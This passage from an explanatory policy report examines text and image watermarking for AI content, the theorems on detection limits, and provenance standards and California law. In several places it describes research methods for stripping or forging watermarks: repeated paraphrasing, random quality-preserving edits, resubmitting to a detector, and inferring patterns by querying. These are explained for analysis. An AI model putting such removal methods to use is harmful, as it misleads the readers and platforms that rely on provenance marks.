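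Even so, 17 per cent is the result for one product and isn't necessarily the ceiling for text watermarks. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compare textGrain with Aaronson's scheme after human editing. They model a very long text of n tokens, in which a share of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the freedom of word choice shrinks like n^(−q). Larger p and q mean heavier editing and more predictable wording, respectively. In textGrain's basic configuration, no test can reliably find the mark once p + q exceeds 1/2. Aaronson's mark is lost only when 2p + q exceeds 1, which allows more editing whenever the wording is at all predictable. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, Aaronson's mark remains detectable and textGrain's does not.

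OpenAI gave up some durability in exchange for more varied answers, but Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy scheme that preserves just as much randomness and stays detectable in cases where textGrain fails. They attribute the weakness to textGrain's particular construction. Their theorem doesn't show how much better another method would do on 400 tokens, but it gives a regulator grounds to ask why a company chose its method. Under a law that refers to the state of the art, that is a better question than whether the method survives editing. Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December and reported detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent on unedited 256-token outputs, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

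### What a positive result means

Even with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the passages being checked carry the watermark. Suppose someone checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 1,000 carry OpenAI's watermark. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the detector finds 800 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 90 per cent of its positive results are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 carry the watermark, it finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of its positive results are wrong.

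| Passages (10,000 in each case) | Share marked | Correct flags | False flags | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited (80% detected) | 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 200 tokens, unedited (80% detected) | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of words replaced (17% detected) | 10% | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of words replaced (17% detected) | 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |

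The low share is realistic in many places. OpenAI's detector looks only for OpenAI's mark, and ChatGPT adds that mark by default only in the EU. Few essays at an American university may carry it, even if many students use ChatGPT. A university could find a larger share of AI text by checking for several companies' marks, but it would also get more false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 1 per cent of unmarked text would together flag about 5 per cent of it.

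A stricter cut-off makes positive results much more reliable. In Meta's tests, textGrain reached 89 per cent detection at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If those rates held in practice, about 90 per cent of positive results would be correct even where only 1 per cent of passages carried the mark. But Meta tested answers to open-ended questions, which leave a lot of freedom in word choice. OpenAI's lower figures at a looser cut-off show how much the type of text matters. For mathematics or short answers, a strict cut-off would miss most marked passages. A school that accuses students should probably accept that, since a missed case does much less harm than a false accusation. A researcher estimating how much AI text is on the web could use a looser cut-off and correct for the errors statistically.

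### Proofreading and restricted detectors

A correct positive result still doesn't show who wrote the text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), text may trigger Claude's mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. Anthropic's August explanation says that a proofread text may contain too few changes for the mark to register. Both statements can be true because detection depends on how much of the wording Claude chose. Correcting six commas leaves almost nothing to detect, while polishing every sentence may leave plenty. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the mark.

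OpenAI's old concern about non-native speakers is therefore still valid. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in text with a stronger watermark than a classmate who has Claude write the essay and then rewords it. Li told 樊 that textGrain cannot separate these cases either, because it detects the statistical link between the words and the key, not whose ideas the words express. This is a strong objection to using watermarks to punish people, but a weaker one to using them to keep AI text out of training data, where it matters little whether a person had the idea first.

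For now, most people can't check a text for a watermark, so a reader who suspects that a product review came from ChatGPT can't use the watermark to find out. Anthropic wrote in August that it would soon offer a detection service. In early December the service was still in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some business customers. OpenAI gives access to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, though anyone can use its tools for checking images and audio.

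The companies have reasonable grounds for restricting access to their detectors. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, and Li adds that an open detector would help people remove the mark, since they could keep changing a few words and resubmitting the text until the result was negative. But restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how often the detectors are wrong, and the published error rates come mainly from the companies that built them. A detector can't be both fully protected against this kind of removal and fully open to outside testing, although Meta's design offers a partial solution. It combines two keys. The provider can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for full verification and to help expose tampering with the public signal.

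## Proofs that watermarks cannot survive a determined attacker

The 17 per cent detection rate for heavily edited text applies only to OpenAI's watermark. A proof could settle whether any watermark can survive a determined attacker, including watermarks not yet invented. Two papers from 2023 contain such proofs, but each proof holds only when its premises do. The better-known formula also has little bearing on watermarks.

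### A ceiling on detection

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can tell two kinds of text apart. Four of the five researchers worked at the University of Maryland, whose research TechNet cited to the Californian senator.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that an AI system writes a text in the set and the probability that a person does. It is 0 if the two sources write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

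The theorem states that a detector's AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. AUROC is a standard measure of detector performance, equal to the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If TV is 0.2, the maximum is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would put at least 32 per cent of pairs of AI and human texts in the wrong order.

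The formula follows from the definition of TV. The texts that a detector flags are a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it can catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the maximum detection rate gives the formula. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If AI wrote half of the texts, the best detector is wrong in (1 − TV)/2 of cases, or 40 per cent for a TV of 0.2.

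The argument that detection is infeasible also assumes that better models bring TV close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues find this intuitive but admit that it is very hard to check, because there are too many possible texts to count. As evidence, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also sorted the vocabulary of four GPT-2 models into five groups and compared the patterns of groups in the models' output with those in human text. TV fell in both cases as the models grew. But sorting words into groups discards information and can only shrink the distance, so the true TV for GPT-2 may have been much larger.

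A more basic reason the formula has little bearing on watermarks is that a watermark raises TV. In the earlier example with 200 free word choices, a detector with the key measured a gap of about 7 standard deviations between marked and unmarked text, which corresponds to a TV very close to 1. The gap would be the same even if the model wrote exactly like a person, because the pattern comes from the key, not the style. The theorem therefore mainly limits detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked text. It limits watermark detection only once someone has rewritten the text enough to destroy most of the pattern.

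Sadasivan and colleagues showed that paraphrasing can defeat watermark detection. When software repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the detection rate for one popular watermark fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Human raters judged that 70 per cent of the paraphrases preserved the content well. In tests on several datasets and models, two rounds of paraphrasing brought the detection rate below 50 per cent. It fell below 10 per cent when the attacker could also pick the version with the lowest detector score, which requires access to the detector. These experiments tested particular watermarks and do not guarantee that the attack would work on future ones.

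### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, from the same department at Maryland, replied to the theorem in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They pointed out that a detector often has more than one text to examine, for instance when someone wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account.

Suppose that 60 per cent of an AI system's posts contain some turn of phrase, that 40 per cent of human posts do, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and the best guess about a single post is wrong 40 per cent of the time. In 100 independent posts, the AI system will use the phrase in about 60 and a person in about 40, so guessing by whether the count is above or below 50 will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, the TV between two collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially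 as the collections grow, and that the number of texts needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured on single texts. If TV halves to 0.1, the detector needs about 400 posts instead of 100.

The reply fails completely if the two distributions are identical, since even a large number of texts then provides no evidence. It also does little to help a teacher with one short essay. The calculation assumes that all the texts come from one source, so it doesn't cover an account whose owner writes some posts and generates the others. Posts that repeat each other add less evidence than independent ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues derive a separate bound for that case. *Who Wrote This?* notes that a longer text may contain more evidence, but that the error need not approach zero as length increases.

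*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts. This criticism is fair for bot accounts, which produce many texts, but less so for single posts. In August 2024 TechNet and its partners objected to labelling everything that users upload. A platform would have to judge each unmarked post by its style, so the theorem supports that objection far better than it supported their earlier claim that platforms couldn't watermark text. Even then, a platform would need some evidence that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small for the posts it receives.

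### A proof about watermarks themselves

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a result that applies directly to watermarks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, which must at least include copying and pasting. Their theorem states that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold:

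- The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

In the proof, the attacker makes one change at a time and keeps only those that don't lower the text's quality. After enough changes, the text is in effect a random good answer to the prompt. The attacker's choices don't depend on the provider's secret key, so neither does the final text. A detector will therefore flag it about as often as unmarked text. If the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the attack can succeed up to 99 per cent of the time. The provider could catch more of these texts only by making the detector less strict, which would also flag more text by people who never used the model.

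The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of which watermark the provider uses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the final text will mean the same as the original. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the attacker needs only another essay that would get the same grade. The European Commission's expert study describes the theorem as showing that an attacker can remove any mark while keeping the meaning, which is more than Zhang and colleagues proved. The difference hardly matters to a student who wants a pass, but it matters more to someone who needs to keep a particular argument or set of facts.

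Some prompts, such as a request to solve a set of equations and give the solution in a fixed format, allow only one good answer. The theorem doesn't apply to these prompts, because no series of small changes can lead to another good answer. But this doesn't help the provider, because the only good answer can't carry a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on three watermarks, using 200-token continuations of news articles. Before the attack, detector scores averaged between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above those of unmarked text. Afterwards they averaged between 0.7 and 1.6, too low for detection at the common 5 per cent threshold. GPT-4, acting as a judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the attacked versions.

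### Do the premises hold?

Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking a text is easier than writing it, though they say they have no formal proof of this. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the premise by comparing the verdicts of automatic judges with 795 human judgements they collected on edited texts. The best automatic judge was wrong about roughly one edit in five. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of edits, so the attacker ends up with either a worse text or one that has barely changed.

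Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the changes lead to a random good answer. They showed language models an edited text and two possible originals, and asked which one it came from. In 4,555 tests, with as many as 1,000 edits per text, the models together identified the right original every time. It may also not always be possible to get from one good answer to another through small edits that keep the quality high. The researchers imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps. The stories halfway between would probably be a muddle, and an attacker who insisted on quality at every step would never get past them.

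In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the attack removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases on average. The success rate fell to about 10 per cent when human reviewers also checked that the text was no worse. The Commission's study cites this as an example of later research calling a theoretical result into question. The proof is still valid, but the experiments cast doubt on whether its premises held for real attackers in early 2025.

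Their results are also less reassuring than the average suggests. The attack sometimes worked even though no text had lost all trace of its origin, so a watermark can disappear well before the second premise holds. The average covers 21 combinations of watermark and attack, several of which hardly ever worked, and a determined attacker would not choose at random. The best attack on each of the three watermarks worked in 18, 23 and 49 per cent of cases after the quality check. These figures are rough because only ten volunteers checked the texts, with no more than 20 texts per combination. None of the three watermarks is the one now in Claude or ChatGPT.

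Zhang and colleagues expected the first premise to become more realistic as models improve, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attack viable. The strongest models in their tests, GPT-4o and o3-mini-high, are now far behind the best available. A success rate of 10 per cent is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could do at the end of 2026.

Time is the other practical limit. One kind of edit in these tests took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours. A student with one essay might accept that, but a spammer with 10,000 posts would need one machine for almost seven years. The spammer would look for a faster method, such as the paraphrasing in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments. Five rounds of it took about 36 seconds for a 300-token passage, or roughly four days for 10,000 passages. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack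 to work against every watermark, and they acknowledge that it isn't very efficient. An attacker who has an equally good model without a watermark needs neither method, because that model can write the text from scratch.

### Marks that nobody without the key can see

Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved a more encouraging result in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. According to the Commission's study, no one without the secret key can feasibly tell the marked model's output from the original model's, even by choosing prompts freely and adjusting them in response to earlier answers. Users therefore can't notice any loss of quality, since that would let them tell the two apart.

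Christ, Gunn and Zamir's guarantee doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because the guarantee concerns what readers can see in unchanged text, while the theorem concerns what remains after an attacker has changed it. A watermark can be perfectly invisible and still easy to remove. Together, the results rebut the objection that a marking law would necessarily spoil the writing, but support the objection that watermarks can't stop everyone.

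The guarantee rests on the cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) illustrates the gap between such proofs and a product. It presents one watermark with a formal guarantee of undetectability, which it calls theoretical, and a second, practical watermark, tested on two small models for robustness and efficiency.

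### Why marks that resist removal are easier to forge

A company has reason to worry about spoofing as well as removal. Suppose a chatbot writes "The vaccine is safe for children" in the middle of a long watermarked answer, and someone inserts "not". If the watermark is robust enough to survive a one-word edit, the detector will still attribute the answer to the company. The Commission's study reports a general trade-off in which techniques that survive substantial editing are open to this kind of forgery, while techniques that nobody can forge are easy to remove. A digital signature, at the other extreme, shows that the text is exactly what the company produced, but changing one comma invalidates it.

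The conflict arises because a watermark detector cannot determine why someone edited a text. Correcting a spelling mistake and reversing a medical claim may each change only one word, so a watermark that survives the first edit will usually survive the second.

Forgers can also try to learn the pattern and write new text that contains it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could infer parts of a simple watermark by querying the model many times. The Commission's study describes later work that automated this process and used the inferred pattern both to forge watermarks and to remove them. This danger doesn't follow from robustness, and better design can reduce it. Wang and Shang describe undetectability as a protection against spoofing, since it is hard for forgers to copy a pattern they can't detect. However, undetectability doesn't stop someone from changing the meaning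 of a genuine answer by adding "not".

*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proposes a text watermark intended to be both robust and unforgeable. That combination is possible if "unforgeable" means only that nobody can put the mark on a wholly new text. To deal with small malicious edits, a provider can use two layers: a robust mark to show that the text came from its model, and a fragile signature to show that nobody has altered it since. If the mark is present but the signature is missing, a reader should conclude that the model wrote something like this text, but perhaps not these exact words. According to the Commission's study, an attacker can still strip the signature and edit the text, so the two layers protect the provider only if people know what a missing signature means.

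### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the attacker has the model itself. The usual text watermark is in the separate software that picks each word, not in the model's parameters, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can avoid the watermark by using other software. The resulting text never has a mark to remove, so this attack requires neither of Zhang and colleagues' premises.

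The alternative is to build the mark into the parameters, which the Commission's study calls structural marking. The study describes two main approaches. One is to include watermarked text in the training data so that the model learns to reproduce the pattern. Marking 5 per cent of the training data made the pattern statistically detectable in one experiment, and 1 per cent was enough in another. The other approach, used by a 2025 method called GaussMark, is to add small random numbers to some of the parameters. The developer keeps these numbers as the key and can later test whether a text shows their influence. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) offers a proof of robustness. Any such proof has to assume limits on what the attacker knows or can do, because a person who holds the parameters can in principle retrain the model until little of the original is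 left.

When the Commission's expert finished the study in January 2026, structural marks gave a weaker signal than ordinary watermarks and needed longer texts. Changing the software doesn't remove them, but further training can, though it takes powerful hardware that most users lack. However, many businesses retrain open models for ordinary purposes, such as teaching them legal vocabulary, and might erase the mark unintentionally. The study still recommends structural marking for open-weight models, and its author opposes solving the problem by restricting such models. Even a perfect structural mark would not cover the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

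### Which legal standards survive the proofs

If a law requires watermarks to be "maximally indelible", and this means that nobody can remove them, Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives a company good grounds for calling the law infeasible, at least for essays, stories and other text that could take many equally good forms. The same objection applies to the word "permanent", which Fábrega and colleagues found in American bills. The doubts about the theorem's premises don't make such a law feasible, because a watermark that an attacker can remove in even 10 per cent of cases is not permanent.

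"Maximally indelible" could also mean as hard to remove as present methods allow. The proofs don't rule that out, but the standard would push companies towards the marks that best survive malicious edits, so a legislator who wants robustness has to decide how much forgery to accept. Wording such as "unable to be easily removed" doesn't specify who must find removal difficult. Half a minute of automatic paraphrasing is easy for a programmer but may not be for someone who has never heard of it.

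The theorem doesn't apply to a standard that lists the edits a watermark must survive, because a watermark that only has to survive listed edits is weak by definition. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are useful for keeping AI text out of training data and for situations where attackers make little effort. A law might require a detector to find 90 per cent of watermarked 400-token passages, both unedited and after a tenth of the words have been replaced with synonyms, while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of unmarked passages. OpenAI's published detection rates are 92 per cent for unedited passages and 66 per cent after the replacements, so its watermark would pass the first test and fail the second. If OpenAI claimed that the second test was infeasible, it would have to support the claim with experiments and the results of other methods, because no theorem would settle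 the question.

A law can reasonably require developers of open-weight models to release a model that marks its text by default, provided that the law allows for a weaker signal. But it can't reasonably hold them responsible for the mark in every later copy, because they can't control what people do with the parameters. A company that offers such a model to the public through its own website runs the software that picks the words, so it can add an ordinary watermark whether or not the developer built one in.

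## Provenance records that depend on many companies

A company that runs its own language model can watermark the text without anyone else's help. It can also attach a provenance record to a picture, but it can't make anyone else keep that record. The picture may pass through an editing program, a messaging app and a social network before most people see it, and any of them may drop the record. No company can provide working provenance alone. But a law can bind all of the companies involved, so the useful question is whether the system would work if they all complied.

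### How a C2PA record works

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes how the C2PA standard protects information about an image's origin. When a company's image generator produces a picture, its software first computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The software then writes a manifest containing the hash and statements such as the name of the AI model and the time of creation. Finally, the company signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds.

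Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recompute the hash from the picture and compare it with the one in the manifest. The hashes differ if someone has altered the picture, and the signature check fails if someone has altered the statements. A forger could create a key and claim to be a camera maker, so the checker also needs to know whose key it is. For this, the system relies on certificates and a list of trusted signers.

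Honest edits also change the hash. If someone brightens the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor computes a new hash and adds a second manifest, which describes the change and refers to the first. It signs this manifest with its own key. A newspaper might add a third when it publishes the picture, and a reader could then follow the chain back to the generator.

The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but the statements may still be false. Fritz points out that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify the statements before signing. When he finished the study in October 2025, the specification also accepted signatures from expired or revoked certificates.

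The record is easy to lose because it is stored in the file beside the image data, not in the pixels. A screenshot copies only the pixels, so the new file lacks the record. Many platforms also remove metadata from uploads to save space or protect users' privacy. Fritz notes that C2PA records often exceed 10 kilobytes and are sometimes larger than the media they describe. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its record when the journalist used the download button but lost it when he right-clicked and chose "Save as".

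### Finding a lost record

An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. If it contains an identifying number, software can read the number and look up the original record in a database. Forty bits would be enough to distinguish about a trillion pictures (2^40). The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested this remedy for stripped records in April 2025. They also suggested fingerprints, which describe a picture's content so that software can match a copy to a database entry even if the copy has no watermark.

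Both remedies depend on yet another party to keep the database online for as long as the picture circulates. For open-weight models, nobody may be able to add records to it. In 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to AB 3211 partly because it required developers to store a fingerprint of every potentially deceptive output. Ball points out in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users generate with it.

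A simpler watermark identifies only the company whose tool made the picture. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, alongside the C2PA records it had attached since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record carries the details and the watermark preserves a signal if the record is lost. The company extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. This kind of watermark can't restore a picture's history, but it may be enough for a rule that only requires that viewers be told AI made the picture.

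### Can a platform detect another company's content?

In their June 2024 letter against AB 3211, TechNet and its partners accepted that a platform could mark content from its own AI tools, but wrote that it was "technically infeasible to accurately and reliably detect" content from another platform's tools. The same groups had used the identical sentence in a 9 April letter against SB 942, which became the California AI Transparency Act (TechNet, 2024).

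The claim is sound for content that carries no mark, because a platform then has to look for traces that AI generators leave by accident. Fritz reports that detectors of this kind are often 80 to 99 per cent accurate in controlled tests, but less accurate on content from generators they weren't trained on. New generators appear constantly, and anyone who wants to fool a detector can add a little noise to the image.

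Detecting marked content is much easier, since the software only has to read a record and check a signature. On 9 May 2024, between the two letters, TikTok said it would automatically label AI content from other companies' tools if it carried a C2PA record (Fortune, 2024). The trade groups repeated their sentence a month later without distinguishing marked content from unmarked. But TikTok's announcement is weak evidence that the labelling works, and later tests of the platforms were discouraging.

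In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One clip can't establish a failure rate, but this was an easy case because the file arrived with an intact record from a well-known company and nobody had tried to hide its origin.

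In a larger test published the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best on images, at 55 per cent. The only videos TikTok labelled were those from its own tool, despite its announcement 17 months earlier. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, the task the trade groups had described as feasible.

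Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

The reasons for the failures are better evidence about feasibility than the percentages are. IPTC maintains the main metadata standards for news photographs. Its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that the generators wrote their labels in different places. OpenAI and Google put them in C2PA records, but used different versions of the specification. Meta used an unsigned IPTC tag. LinkedIn read the C2PA records from both OpenAI and Google but ignored the IPTC tag. Pinterest read the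 tag and OpenAI's records but couldn't interpret Google's more complex ones.

If the three companies' tools supplied roughly equal shares of the test files, a platform that read two of the three kinds of label would score 67 per cent, as both platforms did. A platform that combined LinkedIn's software with Pinterest's would probably have labelled nearly everything. This is strong evidence against the infeasibility claim for files that arrive with their metadata intact. The test doesn't show what happens to pictures that lost their records before upload, for instance because someone took a screenshot.

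For those pictures, a platform would need to read other companies' watermarks, and the trade groups had a better case on this point. Fritz found no common standard for watermarks, so a platform needs a separate detector for each method, and often a secret that the method's owner has good reason to guard. OpenAI's use of SynthID shows that rivals can share a method. But OpenAI's public verifier covered only OpenAI's own content when it launched in May 2026, so a journalist with a picture of unknown origin would have to try one company's tool after another.

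After California's law took effect in August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with enough users to fall under it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. Platforms can't reliably check for watermarks with so few working detectors, but the companies could solve much of this problem by giving platforms access to detectors that work.

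### Were the mandates premature?

The trade groups also argued that rules on provenance were premature, and in 2024 they asked California to wait for federal work on standards. California passed two laws anyway, in September 2024 and October 2025, and divided the duties among the companies that handle a file. The dates below come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended its *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024).

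| From | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Developers of AI generators | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a free tool for checking content |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance records, show users what they contain and do not knowingly strip them |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures |
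| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Put a hidden disclosure in recordings by default on new models |

The platform duty doesn't require platforms to work out whether an unmarked picture came from AI, which is the hardest part of detection. The trade groups' argument about unmarked content is sound, but it doesn't apply to this rule.

In April 2025, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called AB 853's requirements for recording devices "technically infeasible and commercially impracticable". They objected mainly that few devices were ready, writing that only a handful could include provenance information by default and that it was unclear whether any video camera could. They proposed phasing in the requirements and making each manufacturer offer at least one suitable product.

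The committee's staff agreed that few cameras had the feature and added that no smartphone on sale did. But Nikon and Leica had built cameras that could embed the data, and free software was available for images, video and audio. The staff recommended a later start, and the enacted version included one, along with a feasibility clause.

By September 2025, TechNet had dropped the word "infeasible". Its *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote against the bill, acknowledged the later dates and the reference to feasibility, and called the camera rule "commercially impractical". Once a rule excuses whatever is technically infeasible, opponents are left with arguments about cost and demand. Those may be good arguments, particularly for equipment sold to businesses, but legislators can judge them without knowing how a camera signs a file.

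The alert still described further mandates as premature because C2PA and other industry bodies were developing their standards. Later events partly support this. In 2026 Senator Josh Becker, who had written SB 942, proposed SB 1000 to revise it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), he explained that the original law no longer accurately described the leading technologies and that some marking methods were not yet robust. He had also found a gap between the two laws. Developers could mark content in any format, but platforms had to read only formats that followed a widely adopted standard, so both could comply without the viewer ever seeing a label.

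SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the original duties began. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that developers' marks must now comply with, or work with, widely recognised industry standards. The new law also extends the duties to developers with fewer than a million users. By June, TechNet's position on the bill was "support if amended", and nobody had registered opposition.

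California got some details wrong by legislating early, but it fixed them quickly. Waiting also had drawbacks. Four years after C2PA published its first specification in 2021, the system was still largely voluntary, and Indicator found labels on only a third of its test posts. The companies supposedly waiting for the standard were also writing it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so they could postpone a mandate by taking their time.

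A law that refers to "widely adopted" specifications can take effect while engineers are still improving them, because the duty changes with the standard. But if companies are slow to adopt a better specification, platforms have no duty to read records that use it. IPTC found differences between versions of C2PA, so a regulator may also need to specify which versions count.

Time to prepare doesn't fully explain the poor results either. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid* (2024) criticised SB 942 for giving start-ups less than 16 months to build detection tools. The delay to August 2026 gave them more than 22 months, but seven of the 13 companies in Indicator's test still appeared to have no detector. Some may have found the work harder than expected, and others may not have started. A regulator could ask companies to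 name the specific technical obstacles, as Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, did after the first audit so that others could help solve them.

National rules can settle which mark everyone uses. Fritz observes that China requires watermarks on deepfakes, and that companies there could adopt a uniform method if regulators mandated one. European detectors might then need to read Chinese marks too. Indicator's March report lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where labelling rules have been approved or are about to begin. If each country chose its own format, a global platform would face the LinkedIn and Pinterest problem on a larger scale. The EU and California have avoided some of this, according to the academics who chaired the European working group on marking. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator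 Josh Becker's office, they called the two sets of rules aligned.

### Honest users and deceivers

TechNet's June 2024 letter objected more generally that provenance tools help people who act in good faith, but anyone who wants to deceive can strip the record and post a fake as authentic. Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* also argues that bad actors will opt out of disclosures, and the Center for Data Innovation adds that they can use models outside California's reach. All of this is true, and it would be a decisive objection to a law that relied on provenance records to catch people skilled at deception.

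Much misleading content, though, comes from people who don't intend to deceive or don't know how to remove a provenance record. Someone who makes a joke video with Sora and posts it straight to a social network has no reason to remove the record, but strangers may take the video for real once it spreads. The platform removes the record in such cases, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test. A rule for platforms can prevent this without any cooperation from people who want to deceive.

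Camera records, by contrast, help people defend genuine pictures. If a photojournalist's real picture of a politician taking a bribe is dismissed as a deepfake, the photojournalist can point to a signed record from the moment of capture. That record is useful whether or not people who make fakes sign them. The Assembly committee's staff thought cameras were a promising place to regulate because relatively few manufacturers make them, whereas anyone can run an open-weight generator.

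Neither kind of record proves that a picture is truthful. A person can photograph a fake image displayed on a good screen, and the camera will correctly sign that it took a photograph. The committee's staff describe the reverse trick, in which someone makes a real picture appear AI-generated by running it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. Yet the staff summarise California's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and camera content "real". The records can support only narrower labels, such as "taken with a Nikon camera" or "processed by ChatGPT".

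Ball feared that a platform would give a green badge of authenticity to a fake whose provenance record had been removed. AB 853 doesn't require platforms to call unmarked content authentic, but viewers may draw that conclusion themselves, as some did in the labelling experiments. Becker gave a similar reason for revising SB 942, and SB 1000 removes the requirement that developers offer users a visible label. From January 2027, platforms will still have to show the information in hidden records. The risk will therefore depend largely on how they word it and whether they explain that most genuine pictures have no record either.

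### What a record reveals about its creator

TechNet warned that Content Credentials leave widely accessible traces of user data. But a system can show whether AI made a picture without recording the user's name. Fritz notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't require information about the creator, and Fortune reported in 2024 that people using TikTok's AI tools could remain anonymous in the record. The claim that provenance and privacy cannot coexist is therefore weak for AI images.

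An early draft of AB 853 would have created a real conflict between keeping provenance data and protecting privacy. It required platforms to retain any available provenance data, which committee staff pointed out could include personal information. The legislature largely limited the duty to system provenance data. SB 1000 goes further by letting developers' checking tools reveal personal information found in a file only if the person concerned has expressly agreed.

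Provenance records can still put the people who make them at risk. AB 853 also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping digital signatures, which it defines as identifying the user or entity making the statement. A photographer who signs in her own name to claim credit may later regret it if the picture puts her in danger. Camera records must contain the device model and the time, which could be enough to identify one of three people in a room. Users can switch these records off, but they will be on by default, and someone filming police violence may not think to change the setting.

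Checking a record can also compromise the reader's privacy. C2PA allows a company to store the record separately from the picture, and Fritz warns that the company can then see who is checking which file. A database that reconnects watermarked pictures to their lost records could create the same problem. Fritz describes an alternative called SEAL, which publishes the keys through the domain name system so that readers can verify a signature without contacting a central server.

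## Deleting one person's data or one work from a trained model

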